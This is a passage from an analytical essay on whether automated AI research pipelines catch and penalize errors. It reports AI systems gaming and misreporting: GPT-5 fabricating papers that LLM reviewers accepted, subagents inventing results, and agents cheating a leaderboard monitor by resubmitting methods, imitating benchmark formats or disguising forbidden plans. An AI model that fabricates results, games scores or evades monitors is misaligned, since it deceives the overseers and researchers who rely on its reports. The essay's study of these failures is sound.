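In Chauhan's account, the pipeline then widens the gap in three steps. A search for papers about a hypothesis mostly finds papers that support it, a language model turns the mixed evidence into a confident story, and an automated evaluator favors confident, novel claims. Chauhan assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a total amplification of about 2.18.

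Chauhan chose those multipliers with related studies in mind, without measurements from a pipeline, and calls them first-order estimates. One of those studies found that language models overgeneralized scientific claims in 26% to 73% of their summaries, which supports the direction of the effect but doesn't imply a factor of 1.3.

The multiplication is also a problem. Chauhan defines the index as the product of the multipliers, 2.18, but elsewhere multiplies this product by psychology's gap and gets 1.22. No gap can be that large. If 36% of claims are true, a literature in which every claim looked successful would have a gap of only 0.64, about 14% wider than the one Chauhan starts with. Chauhan says that the index isn't a probability, but then it is unclear what we can infer about a system's errors from a value of 2.18.

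A more sensible reading is that the pipeline multiplies the odds of encountering a positive result. Those odds are 92 to 8 in Chauhan's psychology example. Multiplying them by 2.18 raises the share of positive results from 92% to about 96%, which hardly changes the gap, but it halves the share of negative results from 8% to about 4%. A system that reads ten independently drawn papers would then encounter no negative results 68% of the time, compared with 43% without the multiplier. Modest biases could therefore hide the few negative results in a literature, although the size of the effect depends on the assumed multipliers.

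The starting gap is uncertain too, because a replication rate of 36% may understate the share of findings that are true. The 49% rate that Tyner and colleagues found would make the gap 0.43.

Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. Early studies supported it, but a large replication across many labs found little evidence for it. A system that retrieved only the early studies could propose new treatments based on the idea, and an automated evaluator might approve them. This scenario is plausible, but Chauhan describes no test of it, and the failure of ego depletion is famous enough that it is probably in the training data of many language models. Unpublished failures are a greater danger, because no search can find them.

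There is better evidence that language models miss existing warnings. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised serious concerns, and none of the reports mentioned the problem. In another study, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted articles about stem cells in their answers. Both studies concern retractions rather than null results, but a system that misses official retractions is unlikely to detect that unpublished studies are missing.

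Missing null results would mislead human researchers too, and nobody has shown that they mislead pipelines more. The missing results particularly threaten Stewart and Plotkin's route to rigor, because careful labs gain less from reading a distorted literature.

### Whether choosing hypotheses is tied to testing them

In Stewart and Plotkin's model, labs stay rigorous because the effort that improves their hypotheses also goes into testing them. Automated pipelines don't seem to work that way. The AI Scientist proposes ideas in a separate phase before any experiment, and Luo and colleagues had it generate 1,000 ideas without testing any.

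Other designs divide the work further. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes an agent with several roles. A "Theorist" proposes hypotheses at different levels of risk, a "Director" decides which to test, and a "Technician" runs the experiment, with instructions to follow the plan and not invent its own. A developer could rewrite the Theorist's prompt to produce better hypotheses and leave the Technician as careless as before.

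It is also doubtful whether the effort these systems put into ideas makes those ideas more likely to be true. The AI Scientist searches the literature to remove ideas that are too similar to earlier work, but novel ideas may well be false more often than familiar ones. This test of novelty is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which the first AI Scientist called established techniques new and 5 of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a review, cites evidence that ideas from language models can look novel and important but lead to less attractive results than human ideas once the systems carry them out.

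Some links between the two tasks remain. The Theorist reads the log of earlier experiments, and The AI Scientist-v2 builds each stage on the results of the previous one, so false positives can cause errors in a pipeline's later work. But these errors count against the pipeline only if whoever judges its final output can detect them.

Using the same language model to generate and test ideas also links the two, since a better model may improve both. But a developer could still keep the better model and run fewer seeds, which would reduce the work of testing without making the ideas worse. Rigor decayed in the extended version of Stewart and Plotkin's equations when testing could be reduced in this way without affecting the ideas.

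## Whether errors in automated research are caught and charged to their source

An error counts against the pipeline that produced it only if somebody detects it and then treats the pipeline differently. An automated reviewer may detect it in the finished paper, and other agents or people may detect it by repeating the work. In a few fields, an exact verifier can determine mechanically whether a result is correct.

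### Automated reviewers and fabricated papers

Automated reviewers are cheap to run because they read only the paper, but many flaws aren't visible there. In the audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, a language model given only the papers was barely better than chance at identifying flawed projects.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested a more extreme case, papers with no research behind them. OpenAI's GPT-5 invented topics, results and figures for machine learning papers and wrote the papers using one of five strategies for looking convincing, or all five together. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored the papers, and each paper passed or failed on its average score.

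To set a realistic standard, the team had the same reviewers score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. They chose the strict threshold to bring the reviewers' acceptance rate as close as possible to the conference's own rate of about 32%. They set the looser threshold at the lowest score where real papers with that score or higher had at least a 50% chance of being accepted by the conference.

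| What the fabricated paper does | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extraordinary gains | 67% | 82% | 40% |
| Picks favorable comparisons | 32% | 49% | 35% |
| Adds elaborate invented statistics | 54% | 70% | 32% |
| Polishes the presentation | 44% | 59% | 31% |
| Hides a gap in a proof | 35% | 54% | 34% |
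| All five | 52% | 69% | 52% |

The highest pass rate, 82%, applies to one strategy at the looser threshold. But even at the strict threshold, every kind of fabricated paper passed at least as often as submissions to the real conference. A developer who kept the writing instructions that got the most papers past these reviewers would end up with instructions to exaggerate.

The reviewers' concerns would do little to prevent this, because they hardly affected the scores. The model o3 raised most of the concerns, yet it gave acceptance-level scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the strategy. The other two models flagged fewer than one paper in ten.

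Jiang and colleagues recommend that no flagged paper pass unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. By their figures, more than a quarter of the papers with extraordinary gains would still pass at the strict threshold, since 67% were accepted and only 40% flagged. The rule would also block many honest papers. In a test with 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, o3 was explicitly told to look for fabrication while reviewing, and it caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. The other two models caught none of the fabricated papers.

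Adding those instructions also raised the acceptance rate at the strict threshold from 28% to 44%. The rates appear to cover both real and fabricated papers, so some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved.

The program that wrote the papers never received its reviews, so a pipeline that developers selected on review scores over many rounds might fool reviewers more often. All four models date from 2025, and reviewers that can run code or search the literature might catch more of the fabricated papers. The team didn't show these papers to human referees, who might also have accepted some.

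### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

The reviewers in that experiment stayed the same throughout. In the model by Liu and colleagues, authors and reviewers both change their practices in response to each other. Authors do either acceptance-oriented research, designed to please reviewers, or exploratory research, which is less certain to win recognition. Reviewers either assess papers carefully or use proxy assessment, judging by easy-to-check signs of quality such as presentation. Humans and AI systems can follow any of these practices.

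Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that use proxy assessment. An author's payoff is Bp − c, where B is the value of an acceptance, p the probability of getting one and c the cost of the work. The payoff for acceptance-oriented research exceeds the payoff for exploratory research by

α + βy, with α = c_T − c_A + BΔ_C and β = B(Δ_M − Δ_C)

Here c_A and c_T are the costs of acceptance-oriented and exploratory work. Δ_C is how much likelier acceptance-oriented papers are to be accepted than exploratory ones under careful review, and Δ_M is the same difference under proxy review. For reviewers, the advantage of proxy assessment is

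γ + κx, with γ = tL₀ − u − d and κ = tℓ

Proxy assessment reduces a reviewer's effort by t per unit of workload. The workload is L₀ when all authors do exploratory research, and acceptance-oriented research can increase it by as much as ℓ, for instance because authors can produce such papers faster. Reviewers value the accuracy of careful assessment at u, and d is any other disadvantage of using proxies.

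Practices that pay better spread according to two replicator equations, the kind that Ventura used for replicators and discovery researchers:

ẋ = x(1 − x)(α + βy)

ẏ = ρy(1 − y)(γ + κx)

The number ρ is how fast reviewers adapt compared with authors. If β and κ are positive, each side's shortcuts make the other side's shortcuts more rewarding. The community is then bistable, like Stewart and Plotkin's labs, if

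α < 0 < α + β and γ < 0 < γ + κ

The first condition means that authors benefit more from exploratory research when all reviewers are careful, and more from acceptance-oriented research when all reviewers use proxies. The second means that reviewers benefit more from careful review when all authors explore, and more from proxy review when none do. The two stable outcomes are exploratory research with careful review and acceptance-oriented research with proxy review.

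Liu and colleagues illustrate this with numbers they chose rather than estimated from any conference. An acceptance adds 1 to an author's payoff, while acceptance-oriented work subtracts 0.1 and exploratory work subtracts 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, and proxy reviewers accept 65% and 45%. This gives α = −0.1 and β = 0.4, so authors prefer acceptance-oriented work once more than 25% of reviews are proxy reviews. With γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.4, reviewers prefer proxies once more than 50% of authors do acceptance-oriented work.

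If the community is above one of these thresholds and below the other, the two shares initially move in opposite directions, and the outcome depends on which threshold is crossed first. The boundary between the two basins of attraction passes through the point where both shares are at their thresholds, x* = 0.5 and y* = 0.25. It is the downward-sloping curve through that point that satisfies

G(y) − G(y*) = ρ[F(x) − F(x*)]

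where

F(x) = γ log x − (γ + κ) log(1 − x)

G(y) = α log y − (α + β) log(1 − y)

With ρ = 1, a community in which 20% of authors do acceptance-oriented research returns to careful review if proxy reviews initially make up less than about 58% of reviews. If 80% of authors do such research, the threshold falls to about 5%. The paper does not state these thresholds, but they follow from its equations. Of 1,681 starting points on a grid, 532 led to careful review, and 642 did when reviewers adapted four times as fast as authors.

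In this example, reviewers accept 65% of papers in both stable outcomes, so no one could tell from publication counts which one a community had reached. If an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much to science as an exploratory one, the value of accepted work falls from 0.65 per submission to 0.39. If it is worth 1.2 times as much, the value rises to 0.78. The harm therefore depends on the assumed value of acceptance-oriented work. The model describes how rewards for appearances can become entrenched, but it doesn't show that findings become less reliable, because it doesn't include false results or a level of rigor.

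An institution can break the cycle by paying for careful assessments that decide the fate of a fraction a of papers. Authors then face a proxy share of only (1 − a)y, and acceptance-oriented work stops paying even under universal proxy review if

a > 1 + α/β

which is 75% in the example. A reward for careful reviewing works if it exceeds γ + κ, or 0.2. It doesn't have to be permanent. Starting with both shares at 80%, a reward of 0.3 that lasted 43 units of the model's time moved the community into the careful basin, where it stayed after the reward ended.

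These remedies assume that all authors submit equally often, which seems unlikely when pipelines can write papers in hours. Liu and colleagues found that the careful outcome is no longer stable if acceptance-oriented authors produce twice as many papers as exploratory authors, and by their equations 29% more is enough. At twice the output, even a careful audit of every paper would fail, because acceptance-oriented authors would earn 2 × (0.45 − 0.1) = 0.70 per period and exploratory authors 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45. A perfect check failed to protect the careful lab in the two-lab comparison for the same reason. Here too, a charge for each submission would help if it exceeded a quarter of the value of an acceptance.

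### Rerunning code and collecting new data

Repeating the work can reveal errors that no reader could find. The simplest check is to rerun a pipeline's code on the same data, which exposes reported numbers that the code never produced. The fabricated papers in the reviewer experiment would have failed this check immediately. Rerunning the code with new random seeds also shows whether a result was due to luck. Agents can do both with few resources.

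Rerunning code won't catch a mistake in the code or the data, because the mistake produces the same wrong answer every time. Rerunning The AI Scientist-v2's code, for instance, would have reproduced the overlap between training and test data in its workshop paper. Detecting such errors requires examining the code or testing the claim on new data.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents are more limited in fields such as biology than in programming. A programming agent can run each version of its program and discard those that fail, so more attempts leave fewer wrong programs. An agent that analyzes a fixed set of observations can't rule out explanations in the same way. By trying different statistical models, exclusions and corrections, it mostly finds more explanations that fit. The same correlations can't show which explanation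 is true, because that depends on how the data came about. Researchers need an experiment in which the competing explanations predict different results.

In a demonstration of how easily analyses can diverge, two agents analyzed the same US health survey data from 2017–2018. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent reported that symptom scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no relationship (p = 0.855).

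The two results conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 higher. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first. Readers who looked only at statistical significance would still draw opposite conclusions. Rerunning either agent's code would reproduce its result exactly.

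This was one pair of analyses by agents instructed to reach a particular answer, so it doesn't show how often agents do this on their own. It also suggests that agents can use reanalysis to test, without new data, whether a finding is fragile, meaning that reasonable analysis choices can make it disappear. Fa and Culjak accept this and propose that agents spend their effort trying to refute claims. Authors would submit analyses that others can run, and reviewers would have their own agents attack the main claim. Agents make attempting a refutation less work, just as they do other analysis, so authors have less excuse for leaving such attempts out.

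Such attacks could remove weak claims, but surviving them wouldn't establish that a claim is true. One system, POPPER, designs a series of tests to refute a hypothesis while controlling the rate of false positives. So far, it has worked only with existing databases. Fa and Culjak expect the problem to last until agents can run experiments in automated laboratories.

Machine learning experiments already run on computers, so an independent agent can often train a new model or generate new test data for little money. Replicating more claims this way could make smaller penalties sufficient. In the two-lab comparison, the careful lab came out ahead once the probability of replication times the penalty exceeded about 1.1 papers. If careful replicators tested every claim on new data, losing the credit for little more than one paper per failure would be enough, and no careless lab could count on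 escaping. But someone would still have to impose the penalty on the pipeline, and the replicating agents must not share the original agents' mistakes.

### Agents' research judged by people who know the answer

People who have already studied a question can catch problems that a rerun or an ordinary reviewer would miss. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model for tabular data can detect that new data differ from the data it has already seen. The team gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use, and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the results.

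The agents did all the engineering, but the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals that failed and concluded that no useful signal existed. Rerunning its code would not have exposed that mistake.

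Each agent could send its draft to an automated reviewer that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but both kept the design that had caused the problems. Another reviewing tool was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents mentioned this in their final reports.

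The rejection of both papers doesn't show that automated reviewers can recognize bad research. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Automated reviewers also accepted many fabricated papers with spectacular results, while rejecting weak papers that reported their failures. They may respond mainly to how strong the results look, in which case selecting on their scores would favor fabrication over honest failure. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and papers.

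More encouragingly, the team searched the logs and code and found no sign that agents had misrepresented results to make the paper more attractive. Agents started with marketable claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents reported false or invented results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught each one. However, one grader thought the results reflected choices made after seeing the data.

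Two questions can't show how agents perform in general, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. A rerun of the tabular question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar failures. This kind of check also needs experts who have already worked on the question and can spend days on a review, so it could test a few pipelines thoroughly but could not screen their everyday output.

### When failing a test removes the method

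The agents have measurable goals in the best documented case where failure does change what survives. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods that reduce unwanted behavior in other language models. They studied ten kinds of behavior, including deception and flattering agreement with users. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing methods, trying them on a small model and posting the results to a shared leaderboard, where the other agents could copy and extend the code.

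These agents therefore inherit methods from one another, and selection acts on test scores. Copying seems to help. In one experiment, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap to perfect performance with a shared forum and 17.1% without it, although each condition had only one run.

Several rules make it hard to succeed through carelessness or cheating. Each method's score combines three to five benchmarks, and a method gets no credit unless it improves on all of them. A method that damages the model's general abilities is disqualified. Before training, an agent must write a short description of its method and can't change that description afterwards. Automated monitors then compare the description with the code and look for forbidden data. A separate program scores only the methods that the monitors approve, and the agents never see the test examples.

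The best of about 150 noisy scores will usually be too high, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They checked whether the improvements were real in three ways:

1. They scored the methods on a benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of behavior.
2. They used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods and applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements persisted.
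3. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in difficult situations over several turns of conversation. The methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison.

The Petri result is the cleanest evidence because Petri, unlike the hidden benchmark, played no part in selecting the methods. A lucky score on the leaderboard would be unlikely to carry over to a different kind of test. In another experiment, agents that optimized for a single benchmark did not produce methods that worked elsewhere, so the range of tests appears to matter too.

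A monitor that read the full records afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of the benchmarks or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts. Only one, a lucky resubmission, had reached the top three on its leaderboard.

A failed check therefore removes a method, and the other agents have no reason to build on it. But the agent remains, and every new session runs on the same language model with the same tendency to cheat, so the error counts only against the method. The 39 cases include only the cheating that the monitor found, and the monitor used the same language model as the agents. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, but Chen and colleagues warn that other agents might.

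The language model cost about $4 per agent-hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, a modest sum that excludes the computers that train the small models. People had already done the harder work of deciding what to measure and validating the benchmarks.

The protection also depends on keeping some tests out of the selection process. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and its best solution scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had optimized its methods for the Petri score this time, so the score was no longer an independent test.

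### Machine-checked mathematics

An exact verifier prevents false results from passing by luck. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check every step of an argument. If the check works as intended, the false positive rate is zero, so a pipeline can try thousands of problems without adding any false results to the record. This holds whatever the base rate of true claims, which does matter for results without such a check.

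On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

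OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae says outside experts detected it.

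Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but this is a minimum, because nobody could have read the rest carefully in so short a time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs without Lean verification. Nobody appears to have published separate error rates for proofs with and without it.

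Lean doesn't check whether the formal version of a proof matches the one that people read. This mattered for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may therefore be correct, but the Lean check provides little evidence for the paper's argument.

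The computing for a formal check can be affordable. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalize and verify the solution. Finding the solutions in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released in August 2026, cost roughly $2,000, and every argument had a Lean proof. By October, the company was publishing many results without Lean proofs.

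OpenAI takes on the work of checking a proof when it formalizes the proof before release. If it releases an unformalized manuscript instead, other mathematicians have to spend their time checking it, and nothing like a submission charge discourages weak claims. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts had they come from a stranger. A famous company that releases poor work may keep experts' attention for longer than a stranger would.

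Outsiders can't check some claims. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof concerning Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, but withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. The company does promise to withdraw manuscripts it can't fix and keep earlier versions public. It is unknown whether a failed proof changes how the company trains or selects its models.

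### Where self-correction works

If self-correction means removing errors from the published record, it works best in machine-checked mathematics, where most errors never enter the record. Careful methods would also displace careless ones if failed attempts cost the developer enough. But where computing is cheap, a model that guesses wildly and lets the proof checker Lean reject the failures may do just as well as a careful one.

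Both kinds of self-correction are possible in machine learning research with measurable goals. The agents that worked on unwanted behavior come close to having both, since hidden tests reveal false improvements and methods that fail them aren't chosen. This works only while the tests stay hidden and measure what people care about. A developer who keeps choosing pipelines by the same benchmark will eventually select for flaws that the benchmark misses.

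The conditions for catching errors and penalizing their source are much weaker in open-ended machine learning research and unformalized mathematics. Experts can find errors in both, but slowly and at their own expense, and there is little sign that the errors they find affect which pipelines survive. The conditions are weaker still for analyses of existing medical and social data. Agents can show that a claim is fragile, but confirming it takes new observations, which may cost far more than the original paper. If developers reward significant findings in these fields, the 2016 argument that selection on output degrades rigor applies almost unchanged.

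Automated laboratories could help catch errors in chemistry and biology by letting a pipeline test its claims on new material. Nobody seems to have measured whether they do, or to have followed a population of research pipelines over several generations to see whether their false positive rates rise. The second experiment looks feasible with tasks like those in the audit by Luo and his colleagues, where the researchers know the hidden rule. Researchers could copy pipelines in one group according to review scores and in another according to performance on hidden tests, and measure the false positive rate in both.
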